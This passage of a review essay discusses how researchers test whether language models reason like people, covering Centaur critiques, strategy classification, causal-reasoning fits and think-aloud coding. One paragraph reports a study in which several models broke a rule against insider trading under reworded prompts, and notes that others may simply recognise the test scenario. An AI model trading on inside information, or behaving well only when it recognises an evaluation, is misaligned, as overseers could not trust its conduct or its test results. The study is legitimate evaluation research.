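Other critics removed information from Centaur's input. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* (Xie and Zhu, 2025) proposed that the model could often predict a person's next choice from patterns in their earlier ones. For example, if people tend to repeat their last choice, a model can predict the next one quite well without knowing what the choice is about.

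Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested this on the four tasks where Centaur fitted people best. They removed the instructions, removed everything except the choices, or replaced the instructions with an order always to answer "J". Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models on all four tasks when the instructions were missing or false, and on two when it had only the past choices. But it always did best with the original text, so it was using some of the information they removed.

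Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't really understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues. Their experiment with the false order to press J every time is less convincing than the others. Binz and colleagues trained Centaur to predict what participants do, and the transcript showed that participants weren't following that order. A person asked to predict the next choice would probably ignore it too.

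Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, designed a more precise test. They trained 14 smaller models on Centaur's data and distinguished two shortcuts. A model might need only the past choices, or it might also use the transcript's layout without using what the statements say. To test for the layout shortcut, they replaced details such as "a big black square" and the results of each choice with generic placeholders, but kept the layout and past choices.

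Across 27 experiments, the placeholders removed 75.7% of what the models had learned and pushed their predictions below chance. The placeholders would have made little difference if the models had relied only on choices and layout, so this is strong evidence that these models used the content of the tasks. The exact percentage is hard to interpret, because missing information alone should leave a model at chance, so the unfamiliar text may also have confused the models. Oh and Gobet didn't run this test on Centaur itself, but several of their models predicted people about as well as a reproduction of Centaur.

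The same study tested the 14 models on 18 experiments unlike those in the training data. Only three did better than the best language model that had not been trained on human choices. Oh and Gobet conclude that researchers can trust such models on the kinds of experiment the models were trained on, but not yet on other kinds.

#### Predicting a choice and making one

A model can predict a person's next choice well and still behave unlike a person when it plays on its own. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a slot-machine game in which the better machine becomes the worse one after 50 rounds. Suppose a player chooses machine 1 for 55 rounds, notices the change and chooses machine 2 for the other 45. The rule "same choice as last time" correctly predicts 98 of the 99 choices after the first, but a player who followed it would never switch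 machines.

The researchers therefore had Centaur play the game itself, with its own earlier choices in the transcript. Centaur had predicted choices better than Llama did, but it adapted less well to the switch when it played, and in some runs it never changed machine. The comparison data for this game came from a simulated learner, not from people. Centaur also made many more errors than people on a card-sorting test outside its training data, in which players must work out a hidden rule and notice when it changes.

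Binz and colleagues had also run tests of this kind, and Centaur did better in them. In a game where people explore more when they have more rounds left, Centaur scored an average of 54.12, close to people's 52.78, and seemed to explore about as much. Namazova and colleagues used the same game and found that having more rounds left did not have this effect on Centaur's choices. Binz and colleagues had measured total reward and estimated exploration, while Namazova and colleagues measured how often Centaur chose the better machine as the rounds went on. A model can earn about as much reward as people even if it doesn't change its play in the situations where people change theirs.

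In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) gave other language models documents about how one of Centaur's main tasks works. Without any training on human choices, these models could fit people's choices in the task about as well as Centaur. Centaur's good fit on that task is therefore weak evidence of human-like reasoning.

Binz and colleagues, who developed Centaur, do not seem to have published a direct reply. Live Science asked them about a critical study for *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* and had received no answer by publication. Their later work bears on the complaint by Bowers and colleagues that successful prediction explains nothing. According to *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026), Binz and colleagues took a simple, readable model of a task and kept refining it until it predicted people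 nearly as well as Centaur did. In this approach, Centaur shows how much of people's behaviour can be predicted, and the simple model explains that behaviour. Centaur can be useful for this even if it reasons nothing like a person.

### What a passed test rules out

A diagnostic test can rule out only the strategies that would have given a different result. Suppose a new model, like people, rated the campaign for rightfully convicted prisoners much lower than the one for wrongfully convicted prisoners. It couldn't be ignoring the revision. It also couldn't be counting pleasant words, because "rightfully" is more pleasant than "wrongfully" and would have raised the rating.

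But the model might have stored the common opinion that guilty people should stay in prison. It would then give the right ratings without weighing the prisoner's guilt against anything else. This strategy and the human one predict the same change, so the likelihood ratio between them is still 1. To separate them, the researcher would need a case where the stored opinion and people's reasons lead to different answers, perhaps a campaign to release a guilty prisoner who is dying and no longer a danger to anyone. A model that passed that test might still have stored an opinion about dying prisoners.

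Libert and colleagues faced this problem with a published scenario that tempts a model into insider trading. They changed superficial features of the text that should make no moral difference. The behaviour of four models changed severely, but Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B never broke the rule against insider trading in 27,000 altered trials. These three models may have a firm disposition against insider trading, or their training may have taught them to recognise this scenario and refuse. Changing the wording can't show which explanation is right if the models still recognise the scenario. Libert and colleagues therefore wrote new scenarios for their main study, so that there were no published answers a model could have learned.

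## Inferring a strategy from the pattern of ratings

A set of related questions can distinguish more strategies than a single diagnostic question, because each strategy predicts a pattern of answers across the set. Psychologists used this idea with children long before anyone tried it on language models.

### Children and the balance scale

In the balance-scale task, a child sees blocks at various distances from the middle of a scale and predicts whether it will tip left, tip right or stay level. The correct method is to multiply the number of blocks on each side by their distance from the middle and compare the products. Robert Siegler, who introduced his approach in *Three aspects of cognitive development* (1976), proposed that children use simpler rules first. With Rule I, a child looks only at the number of blocks. With Rule II, the child also looks at distance, but only if the numbers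 are equal. With Rule III, the child always considers both and guesses when they conflict. Rule IV is the correct method. Later researchers proposed another rule, in which the child adds the number of blocks and their distance instead of multiplying them.

Hofman, Visser and colleagues (2015), in *The Balance-Scale Task Revisited*, list the percentage of correct answers that each rule predicts. These are five of their ten kinds of problem:

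| Problem | Rule I | Rule II | Rule III | Addition | Rule IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the numbers differ | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Only the distances differ | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Conflict, more blocks win, adding works | 100 | 100 | 33 | 100 | 100 |
| Conflict, more blocks win, adding fails | 100 | 100 | 33 | 0 | 100 |
| Conflict, greater distance wins, adding fails | 0 | 0 | 33 | 0 | 100 |

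On a test with equal numbers of these five kinds of problem, children using Rule I, Rule III and the addition rule would all score 60%, but the pattern of their answers would distinguish the three rules.

In Siegler's method, called rule assessment, the researcher writes down the answers that each rule predicts, then assigns each child to the rule that best matches the child's answers, allowing for a few slips. Hofman and colleagues point out that the method has no statistical test of whether the best-matching rule fits well, and that it can find only rules the researcher has already thought of. They instead used latent class analysis, which groups children with similar patterns of answers and estimates how many groups there are.

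Among 779 children who took the test on paper, the analysis found nine groups. Six matched clear rules, including Rules I, II and IV and the addition rule. Children who played an online version with a time limit, feedback and rewards fell into four groups, none of which clearly matched those rules. They did better when the two products differed more, which Siegler's rules don't predict. The online players were younger on average, but the result suggests that the format of a task can change how people do it. Researchers who compare people with language models rarely give both exactly the same format.

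### When the true strategy is not on the list

Psychologists also classify the strategies that adults use to choose between options. Someone guessing which of two cities is larger might know whether each has an airport, a university and so on. With a weighted strategy, they weight each clue by how informative it is and add up the results. With an equal-weight strategy, they count the clues in each city's favour. With "take the best", they go by the most informative clue on which the cities differ and ignore the rest.

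Moshagen and Hilbig (2011), in *Methodological notes on model comparisons and strategy classification*, simulated 1,000 people who used none of these strategies. They picked the first city to reach three favourable clues, guessed if neither did, and erred at random 10% of the time. A standard method for finding the best-fitting strategy should have left them all unclassified, but it classified about 85% of them, roughly half as weighted and half as take-the-best.

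The simulated people had to guess on one of the three kinds of item, so their choices departed from the weighted strategy about 50% of the time on that kind and about 10% on the other two. The average, 23%, was under the method's limit of 30%, but careless slips should be about equally common on every kind of item. When Moshagen and Hilbig first tested whether each strategy fitted the choices well by itself, 95.5% of the simulated people went unclassified. The extra test excluded only 6–10% of the simulated people who had used one of the three strategies.

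### Two causes of one effect

In *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026) fitted an explicit model of reasoning to the ratings of more than 20 language models. They compared the results with answers from 48 students in an experiment from Rehder and Waldmann's *Failures of explaining away and screening off* (2017).

Each story in the experiment describes two causes that can independently produce the same effect. In one, high urbanisation and low interest in religion each cause high socio-economic mobility. The students were unlikely to know much about such subjects, and some read versions with a variable reversed so that beliefs about real societies would tend to cancel out.

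People and models then answered 11 questions on a scale from 0 to 100. For example, they might rate how likely low interest in religion is in a society with high mobility and high urbanisation. The stories don't specify how strong or how common the causes are, so no single number is correct, but each judge's answers should still be consistent with one another.

The wet lawn shows how. A wet lawn makes it more likely that it rained and also more likely that someone left a sprinkler on. If you then find the sprinkler running, rain becomes less likely again, because the sprinkler already accounts for the water. This drop is called explaining away:

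EA = P(C₁ present | effect present, C₂ absent) − P(C₁ present | effect present, C₂ present)

If you know nothing about the lawn and the two causes are independent, the sprinkler tells you nothing about rain. A judge who still treats one cause as evidence about the other commits a Markov violation:

MV = |P(C₁ present | C₂ present) − P(C₁ present | C₂ absent)|

People often explain away too little and commit Markov violations. Rehder and Waldmann call the underlying bias "rich-get-richer" because people treat the presence of one cause as a sign that the other is also present.

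To describe each judge's reasoning, Dettki and colleagues used a formula called a leaky noisy-OR:

P(effect | C₁, C₂) = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − m₁)^C₁(1 − m₂)^C₂

C₁ and C₂ are each 1 if that cause is present and 0 if it is absent. The strength m is the probability that a present cause produces the effect. The background b is the probability that something unmentioned produces the effect. A computer searches for the values that bring the formula's predictions closest to the judge's 11 answers.

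For example, if each cause is present half the time and has a strength of .8, and the background is .1, the probability of the effect is .10 with neither cause, .82 with one (1 − .9 × .2) and .964 with both (1 − .9 × .2 × .2). If the effect has occurred and the second cause is absent, the probability of the first cause is .82/(.82 + .10), or .89. If the second cause is present, it is .964/(.964 + .82), or .54. Explaining away is the difference between the two, .35, compared with only about .1 in the human data.

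Weak explaining away can be reasonable if someone believes the causes are weak. Someone who puts the causal strengths (m) at .4 and the background (b) at .3 should explain away by only about .10. But they should also rate the effect at 30 when both causes are absent, and no values of m and b can produce a Markov violation. A researcher therefore needs to compare a person's answers to several questions to tell a bias from a reasonable belief that the causes are weak.

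### High agreement, different reasoning

The rank correlation between the models' answers and the students' reached about .85. Yet most models explained away far more than the students did, and most treated the two causes as independent or nearly independent. A minority violated the Markov condition in the way people do.

Most models also followed the stated causal rule more strictly than the students did. Dettki and colleagues measured this by subtracting the background from the average strength. A score of 1 means that a judge treats the stated causes as always sufficient and nothing else as relevant. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to 1. The students seem to have allowed more for causes that the story didn't mention.

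Two invented judges show how such differences can coexist with a high correlation. The strict judge uses the strengths of .8 and background of .1 from the example. The loose judge uses strengths of .4 and a background of .3, and violates the Markov condition by 10 points.

| Question | Strict judge | Loose judge |
|---|---|---|
| Effect, if both causes are absent | 10 | 30 |
| Effect, if one cause is present | 82 | 58 |
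| Effect, if both causes are present | 96 | 75 |
| Cause, if the other is absent | 50 | 45 |
| Cause, if the other is present | 50 | 55 |
| Cause, if the effect is present and the other cause absent | 89 | 66 |
| Cause, if the effect is present and the other cause unknown | 66 | 60 |
| Cause, if the effect and the other cause are present | 54 | 56 |
| Cause, if the effect is absent (three questions) | 17 | 38 |

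The judges put the 11 questions in almost the same order, so the rank correlation between their ratings is .99. But the strict judge explains away by 35 points and the loose judge by 10. Almost anyone who understands the story will rate the effect as more likely with two causes than with none, which makes much of the order weak evidence of strategy.

The students and the models may also have understood the task differently. Dettki and colleagues acknowledge that the prompts didn't say whether to consider causes outside the story. A student may have thought about a real society, where many things affect mobility, while a model may have treated the story as a self-contained exercise. Telling both groups that no other causes exist would help distinguish differences in reasoning from differences in interpretation.

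Another possible reason is that the students' slider started at 50, which may have kept their answers near the middle. Their average answers covered a range of 66 points. If the strict judge's answers were squeezed into that range, explaining away would fall from .35 to about .27, still well above .1. Squeezing can't create a Markov violation either, because two equal answers stay equal. So the slider probably explains only part of the difference.

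### Abstract wording, irrelevant text and chain of thought

Dettki and colleagues also tested whether the models reasoned the same way when the prompt changed. In the abstract versions, they replaced the variables with random strings such as "u8jzPde0Ig", so that a model couldn't rely on information about cities or religion from its training. In the overloaded versions, they added irrelevant text, either filler Latin or a sentence from another story. They gave the models each version with and without an instruction to think step by step.

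Irrelevant text made the noisy-OR fit less well, especially in the abstract stories. Many models explained away less, and Markov violations became more common, though they were still less common than among people. Chain of thought largely restored explaining away and made many models more consistent across the versions. Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly changed under any condition. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite varied considerably when it answered directly and much less when it reasoned first.

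If a model gives the same pattern of ratings without the familiar words, it probably isn't just recalling facts about the subject. It might still have learned the general pattern from textbooks, which often discuss explaining away. These tests also can't show whether the models react to distraction as people do, because nobody collected human answers to the abstract or overloaded versions.

Chain-of-thought prompting generally raised the correlation with human ratings for the models that had correlated least. It also strengthened explaining away in many models, and this effect was already stronger in most models than in people. A prompt that improves agreement with human ratings can therefore leave a model's reasoning no more humanlike, or even make it less so.

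### Four earlier models

In an earlier study using the same human data, *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?*, Dettki, Lake and colleagues (2025) found rank correlations with people of .63 for Claude 3 Opus, .63 for GPT-4o, .46 for GPT-3.5 and .37 for Gemini Pro.

Claude and GPT-4o explained away more than people did. GPT-3.5 and Gemini did the opposite, rating one cause as more likely when the other was present, even when the effect had already occurred. Their Markov violations were also larger than people's. The models that agreed least with people exaggerated the human bias, while those that agreed most showed less of it, so correlation with people's ratings would have been the wrong basis for choosing a model to study this bias.

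The researchers then fitted a second model, the mutation sampler, which psychologists had designed to explain the human errors. It represents someone who imagines a situation with all the variables present or all absent, then changes one variable at a time and keeps count of the situations they pass through. With unlimited steps, the count gives the correct probabilities. If the person stops after a few steps, the count includes too many situations with everything present or everything absent, so the causes seem to go together.

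The mutation sampler fitted people and every language model except GPT-4o better than the standard causal model did. The improvement was largest for GPT-3.5, where the average error fell from 19.4 points to 13.9. This is evidence that these models tended to associate the causes with each other, but not that they imagined situations one by one. A model that had only learned from text that the things in a story tend to go together might give similar answers.

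### Overfitting and held-out questions

A formula with enough adjustable numbers can fit any set of answers. With 11, one for each question, it could reproduce all 11 answers without explaining any of them. This problem, called overfitting, occurs when a formula captures quirks of the answers it was fitted to that won't recur in others.

One safeguard is to penalise extra parameters, which are the numbers that the researcher adjusts to make the formula fit. The Akaike information criterion does this:

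AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of parameters and L is the highest probability the model can give to the observed answers. Lower values are better, and each extra parameter adds 2 points, so it must improve the fit enough to offset them.

Dettki and colleagues (2025) compared a version in which both causes had the same strength with one in which the strengths could differ. For people, the extra parameter raised the correlation between predicted and actual answers from .770 to .783, but the AIC also rose, from 114.4 to 115.4, so the better fit didn't justify the extra parameter. The AIC fell for all four language models, but only by about 1 or 2 points. The fitted strengths of the two causes differed by .12 on average for people and by at least .45 for the models. This suggests that the language models relied more on prior knowledge about the subjects of the stories, while the students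 mostly used what the experimenters had told them.

Held-out prediction is a more direct safeguard. In the 2026 study, Dettki and colleagues fitted the noisy-OR to 10 of the 11 questions, used it to predict the answer to the remaining one, and repeated this for each question. They summarised the results with:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

Here y is an actual answer, ŷ is the prediction and ȳ is the average answer. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no better than always predicting the average, and a negative value means worse than that. Several models came close to or exceeded the human result, especially with chain of thought. The noisy-OR therefore describes a real regularity in their answers rather than just overfitting them.

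A high R² for both people and a model doesn't mean that they reason alike, because the researchers fitted the formula to each judge separately. The strict and loose judges would both get a high R² with quite different values of m and b. A more direct test would fit the formula to people's answers and see how well those same values predict a model's. Since all 11 questions here concern two causes of one effect, another test would use a different causal structure, such as a chain in which one event causes a second, which causes a third.

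### Testing a theory of consumer choice

An explicit theory can also predict how a judge's answers should change with the circumstances. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, tested 12 language models against a recent theory of how context affects people's choices. According to the theory, a shopper first decides what kind of purchase they are making. If it is a treat, they pay more attention to quality, and if it is a routine purchase, they pay more attention to price. They then value each product as:

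value = (weight on quality × quality) − (weight on price × price)

Suppose a fancy jar of jam is 4 points better than a standard jar and costs 5 points more. A shopper who gives quality and cost a weight of 1 each buys the standard jar. If buying a treat raises the weight on quality to 1.5, the fancy jar's advantage in quality is worth 6 points, and the shopper buys it. But a shopper who added a 2-point bonus to anything fancy would buy it too. Making the fancy jar another 2 points better would distinguish the two strategies, because its value would rise by 3 points for the shopper who changed the weight and by only 2 for the shopper who added the bonus.

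Sun and colleagues used the same logic in about 140,000 trials with 100 products. Each model chose between a standard and a premium version after reading a cue that suggested either a treat or a practical purchase, such as paying with a gift card or from a checking account. The researchers varied the premium version's price and quality slightly to measure how much the model's preference depended on each. In simplified form, they fitted:

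preference for premium = β₁T + β₂ log r + β₃(T × log r)

T is 1 for a treat and 0 for a practical purchase, and r is how far the premium version's price or quality has risen. β₁ is the fixed bonus, β₂ is the ordinary sensitivity to price or quality, and β₃ is how much that sensitivity changes when the purchase is a treat. The theory predicts that buyers of a treat are less sensitive to price and more sensitive to quality.

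Like people, every model chose the premium version more often after a cue that suggested a treat, and on average such cues more than doubled the rate. But across ten of the models and five types of cue, only 26% of combinations showed both predicted changes in sensitivity. If each sensitivity were equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the other, 25% would match by chance. All ten models preferred lower prices and higher quality under both kinds of cue, so they weren't choosing at random. Their choices moved in the same direction as people's, but mostly not for the reason the theory gives for people.

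Sun and colleagues conclude that the models' decision mechanisms differ from people's. This conclusion depends on whether the theory is right about people, because the researchers didn't give people the same questions. They took their human predictions from earlier studies, whose cues may have differed in important ways. The 2026 causal study is stronger here because people and models answered the same 11 questions. Sun and colleagues also accept that matching behaviour wouldn't have shown a shared mechanism.

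### Strategies that the chosen items cannot separate

Suppose someone chooses between political candidates on four features, with weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1. The first feature outweighs the other three combined, so whenever the candidates differ on it, this person makes the same choice as someone who looks at the first feature alone.

In *Classifying strategy use in multiattribute subjective choice*, Banavar and Bansak (2026) ran into this problem when they studied how people chose between immigrants to admit, Senate candidates and climate policies. When the two options differed on every feature, their method classified about 54% of people as using take-the-best and 30% as using a weighted strategy. Some people in the take-the-best group may have weighed every feature but cared far more about one than the rest. The researchers therefore also looked at how long people took, and found that those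 classified as using simpler strategies generally answered faster.

Likert-style ratings could help researchers infer a rater's strategy. If two candidates match on the most important feature but differ on the others, someone who weighs every feature would rate them differently, while someone who looks only at the most important one would rate them the same. This works only if the researcher includes such pairs and the scale is fine enough to show small differences.

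Researchers can look for these blind spots before they collect data by simulating judges who use each strategy, running the simulated answers through the fitting method and checking whether it recovers the right strategy. When Banavar and Bansak did this, their method classified most of the simulated judges who chose by coin flip as counting the features in each option's favour. They concluded that their results probably overstate how many people use that strategy and understate how many guess.

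## Comparing the reasons people and models give

Two voters who choose the same candidates by different strategies would probably explain their choices differently. Researchers can therefore ask people and models for their reasons and compare these as well as their answers. An explanation may not reflect what produced an answer, but it can reveal differences that ratings alone do not.

### From transcripts to categories

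In the think-aloud method, people say whatever comes to mind while they solve a problem, and a researcher studies the transcript to work out their steps. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon drew on such reports for the General Problem Solver, an early computer model of human thinking. A rationale written after answering is easier to collect, but it gives people time to make their reasoning seem neater than it was.

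In *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had 640 people think aloud while playing the Game of 24, in which players combine four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. Suppose the numbers are 1, 2, 3 and 4. One player says "four sixes are 24, so I need a six" and gets it by adding 1, 2 and 3. Another multiplies 2 by 3, then by 4, then by 1. Both reach 24, but only the first set a subgoal and worked back from the target. In the study, only 9% of the recorded attempts contained a subgoal.

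To compare people with a model, a researcher gives both the same problems and instructions, such as to say everything that goes through their minds. The researcher defines the possible strategies, with rules and examples for recognising each one. At least two coders then label the transcripts separately, without knowing which came from people. If the coders agree well enough, the researcher counts how often each strategy appears in each group and which strategies tend to follow which. But in *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, Powdthavee (2026) had to drop a planned test of models' moral reasoning because agreement on the codes was too low (κ = .41 and .37).

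Hiding the source is hard, because a coder can often recognise a model's writing by its length and neat layout. Coding by hand is also slow. Wurgaft and colleagues' two human coders took an average of 8 hours and 15 minutes to code 50 attempts, so all 4,947 usable ones would have taken over 800 hours. Claude 3.5 Sonnet coded them all in under two hours for $74, but it agreed with the human coders less than they agreed with each other.

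Thinking aloud might also change how people think. In the Game of 24, people who thought aloud solved 49% of the problems and people who worked silently solved 53%, but chance could explain the difference. Those who thought aloud also took about seven seconds longer per problem, but the same problems were hard for both groups. Missing speech may be a bigger difficulty. Wurgaft and colleagues discarded 1,240 of 6,400 attempts because the recordings contained nothing relevant to the task. A model told to think aloud will nearly always write something, so a comparison can include every model response but only the more talkative people.

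### Right answers and sound arguments

In *Comparing Inferential Strategies of Humans and Large Language Models in Deductive Reasoning*, Mondorf and Plank (2024) classified language models' reasoning using strategy categories from research on people. The categories came from a 2002 study by Jean-Baptiste Van der Henst and colleagues, who had people think aloud while solving logic puzzles about coloured marbles in a box. Mondorf and Plank gave the same 12 puzzles to five open models, five times each, and told them to think aloud. Two students coded the 300 responses by hand and agreed almost perfectly (κ = .98).

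One of the puzzles makes three statements:

- There is a pink marble if and only if there is an olive marble.
- If there is an olive marble, there is a brown marble.
- There is either a brown marble or a black marble, but not both.

LLaMA-2-70B reasoned in two different ways on two runs of the same puzzle, which asks whether it follows that there is either a pink marble or a black marble, but not both. On one run it used supposition following, which means assuming that a particular marble is present and tracing the consequences. It supposed that there was a pink marble and inferred that there was also an olive one, then a brown one, and therefore no black one. On the other run it used chain construction, which links if-then statements without assuming that any of them applies. It reasoned that if there is a pink marble, there is an olive one; if there is an olive one, there is a brown one;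 and if there is a brown one, there is no black one. It concluded that if there is a pink marble, there is no black one.

In both runs, the model considered only boxes with a pink marble and concluded that the statement follows. A box containing only a brown marble fits all three statements but has neither a pink nor a black marble, so the conclusion doesn't follow. Van der Henst and colleagues had seen people make the same kind of mistake. The model changed strategy between the runs but left out the same case, and comparing only the answers or only the strategies wouldn't show both of these facts.

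The coders also recorded whether each argument was sound, meaning that its steps really followed from the statements.

| Model | Correct answers | Sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 46.7% | 0% |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 40.0% | 15.0% |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 56.7% | 31.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 55.0% | 25.0% |
| Zephyr-7B | 45.0% | 25.0% |

LLaMA-2-7B gave the correct answer 28 times out of 60 but never gave a sound argument. Since each puzzle had only two possible answers, guessing would have done about as well. Correctness and soundness correlated at .45 across all responses, and models sometimes reasoned soundly and then gave the wrong answer.

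These models date from 2023 and current ones are much better at logic, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest. But the study shows why researchers should code both which strategy a judge uses and how well the judge carries it out. LLaMA-2-7B looked fairly human by strategy alone, since it followed suppositions and built chains as people do. The people in the 2002 study solved every puzzle, though not always for the right reasons. Nobody reported how often their arguments were sound, so we can't say how far the models fell short of people on that measure.

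### How often each strategy appears

Mondorf and Plank also compared how often people and models used each strategy. The figures below are percentages of all the strategies that coders identified in each group.

| Strategy | People | LLaMA-2-70B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw one diagram of all the possibilities | 34 | 0 | 0 |
| Follow a supposition | 21 | 42 | 38 |
| Build a chain of if-then statements | 25 | 47 | 11 |
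| Combine statements into new ones, step by step | 19 | 3 | 38 |
| Join everything into one long statement | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Use formal logic or a truth table | 0 | 6 | 9 |

The biggest difference is that people drew diagrams and the models never did, but people had pencil and paper, while the models could only write text. If we leave out the diagrams, the human figures become 32% for suppositions, 38% for chains and 29% for combined statements. LLaMA-2-70B then looks closer to people on the first two, though it still hardly ever combined statements. This adjustment assumes that people without paper would have used the other strategies in the same proportions as before, which nobody tested.

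The results also depend on whether percentages are calculated from all responses or only from the strategies found. LLaMA-2-7B followed a supposition in only 20% of its responses, but this made up half of the strategies that coders found, because at least 48% of its responses contained no recognisable strategy. A share of strategies shows which strategy a person or model uses most often, but not how often they use any strategy.

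In a much larger study, *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025) looked for smaller components of reasoning. They listed 28 elements from cognitive science, including breaking a problem into parts, checking a step, working backwards from a goal, and self-awareness, which here means assessing one's own knowledge and abilities. GPT-4.1 then marked where each element appeared in a transcript and scored it 0 if absent, 1 if partly present and 2 if clearly present.

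The study contains 192,212 reasoning traces from 18 models and 1,346 from people thinking aloud. Most of the model traces concern problems that no person in the study attempted, so they don't bear directly on the comparison. For that, Li and colleagues wrote 30 problems that people and models both solved. Fifteen models produced one trace for each problem, for a total of 450. People supplied most of the evidence on these problems, with about 45 traces per problem against 15 from models.

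The weaker point is the variety of problems and models. Thirty problems are few for conclusions about reasoning in general, and the 15 models aren't all independent, because at least six learned from the output of a single model, DeepSeek-R1. More traces from the same models would make their averages more precise but wouldn't show whether other models reason the same way.

One of the matched problems concerns a close friend who takes a day or two to answer texts but is warm in person. A participant and Olmo-3-7B, a small open model, both concluded that the two friends had different communication styles. In 285 words, the participant talked about feeling hurt and needing reassurance, while the model took 744 words to work through the case step by step, like an outsider. A study that recorded only their conclusions would have counted this as perfect agreement.

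Every element that people used also appeared in the models' traces. After adjusting for length, Li and colleagues still found 25 of the 28 elements more often in the models. Only self-awareness and context awareness (paying attention to one's circumstances) were more common in people, by 7.5% and 21.6%.

The adjustment divides by the logarithm of a trace's length, which grows much more slowly than the length itself. Olmo's trace was 2.6 times as long as the participant's, but its divisor would be only about 15% larger. If the number of elements grows faster than the logarithm, the models will appear to use more elements simply because they write more. Li and colleagues also point out that people tend not to mention steps they have practised often, so speech can leave out some of what they do.

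#### Successes and failures

People were also right less often than models. The published averages imply that about 38% of the human traces and about 80% of the model traces led to a correct answer. Comparing all the traces therefore means comparing mostly failed human attempts with mostly successful model ones.

| Average score, from 0 to 2 | People, correct | People, all | Models, correct | Models, all |
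|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Context awareness | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Logical coherence | 1.81 | 1.32 | 1.94 | 1.90 |
| Checking steps | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.67 |

Among correct traces, models show slightly more self-awareness than people, people still show more context awareness, and the gap in logical coherence nearly disappears. People's overall lead in self-awareness seems to come partly from those who were struggling and said so, for example by saying they were not good at this type of problem.

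When a problem had no checkable answer, GPT-4.1 graded responses against an answer written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. The accuracy figures may therefore favour other language models over people with sensible but different ideas.

The most useful finding is that people's incorrect traces were much less coherent than their correct ones (1.02 versus 1.81), while models' coherence was only 0.18 lower in incorrect traces. The models' incorrect traces instead showed much less checking (0.21 versus 0.79). A reader can often tell that a person's reasoning has gone wrong because it rambles, but may find a model's mistaken argument as smooth as a correct one.

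#### The order of the steps

Two people might both break a problem into parts and check their work, but one might check each part while the other checks only the final answer. To study the order of reasoning elements, Li and colleagues linked each marked passage to the one that followed it, overlapped it or lay inside it. They built one sequence by starting with the element that most often came first and repeatedly following the most common link to a new element, up to seven elements. They built a second sequence from the links most strongly associated with correct answers.

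In the large collection of model traces, the models most often began by reasoning forward from the given facts, as they did in 45% of traces on problems that called for a diagnosis and a remedy. The sequence most associated with success instead began by picking out the relevant details. On the matched problems, the most successful sequences for people and for models shared five of their seven elements. This overlap may reflect the problems more than the solvers, since anyone who diagnoses a problem well has to find the relevant facts.

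Li and colleagues then gave the models instructions based on the successful sequences. The accuracy of the five strongest models rose by 9.7 percentage points on the least structured problems, while that of the weakest models fell by 3.6 points across all problems. The order of steps therefore appears to affect strong models' answers, not just their writing style. The result doesn't show that the models normally reason in the order they write, because the instructions changed what they did.

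### The reasons behind a rating

Laverghetta, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) collected both ratings and reasons in *How do Humans and Language Models Reason About Creativity?* Seventy-two people with degrees in science or engineering rated the originality of ideas for solving practical problems, such as helping people with learning impairments remember information. They rated each idea from 1 to 5 and explained the rating in a sentence or two. They then rated three qualities that researchers regard as parts of originality: how clever, uncommon and remote from everyday ideas each idea was.

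About half of the participants first saw three example ideas with originality scores of 1, 3 and 5. GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku did the same task with and without the examples. Laverghetta and colleagues compared the participants' and models' originality ratings with scores from an earlier panel of trained raters.

The examples hardly helped people, whose correlation with the panel was .44 without them and .47 with them. The two models' correlations rose from .60 and .67 to .74 and .76. Judged by ratings alone, the models were better stand-ins for the panel than the participants were, even without the examples.

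People's ratings of the three qualities correlated with their originality ratings, and with one another, at .45 to .67, so people were treating the qualities as related but distinct. When the models saw the examples, some of their correlations rose to as much as .99. If a model's cleverness and originality ratings correlate at .99, it is giving almost the same rating twice. Although the examples brought the models' scores closer to the panel's, they also made the models less like people in how they distinguished the qualities.

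When people saw examples, by contrast, their originality ratings became less closely tied to remoteness. The ratings also became more closely tied to cleverness, but this change was not statistically significant, so it is too early to say that examples make people value cleverness more. In their explanations, people who saw no examples made more comparisons with other ideas. Laverghetta and colleagues suggest that these participants had to search their memories for something to compare with, which would draw their attention to how unusual an idea was.

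The models' explanations were more alike than people's. One participant praised an idea for using "gamification and behavioral conditioning", and another pointed out that people could replay a recording as often as they needed. All three published samples from GPT-4o-mini contrast what is familiar about an idea with what is new. One describes flashcards as a common tool but putting them on a phone's lock screen as a unique use.

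Part of this contrast may come from the order in which the instructions asked for ratings and explanations. People explained their originality rating before they rated the three qualities. The models gave all four ratings first and the explanation last, in a single reply. Laverghetta and colleagues treat the models' mentions of cleverness and remoteness as a sign that they do not clearly separate these qualities from originality, but the models may have mentioned them because they had just rated them. Having the models explain before rating the qualities, as people did, would show how much of the difference comes from the order. The order is less likely to explain why the examples raised the correlations, because the order was the same with and without examples.

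### When the texts look alike

Coding explanations by hand takes effort, so some researchers use software to measure how similar the explanations are. Hua, Jiao and Song (2025) did this in *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters*. Seven models and an experienced rater scored 30 emails that American students of Chinese wrote for an exam task, giving each email a score from 0 to 6 and a rationale.

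The software turns each rationale into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its content. Cosine similarity then measures how closely two lists point in the same direction:

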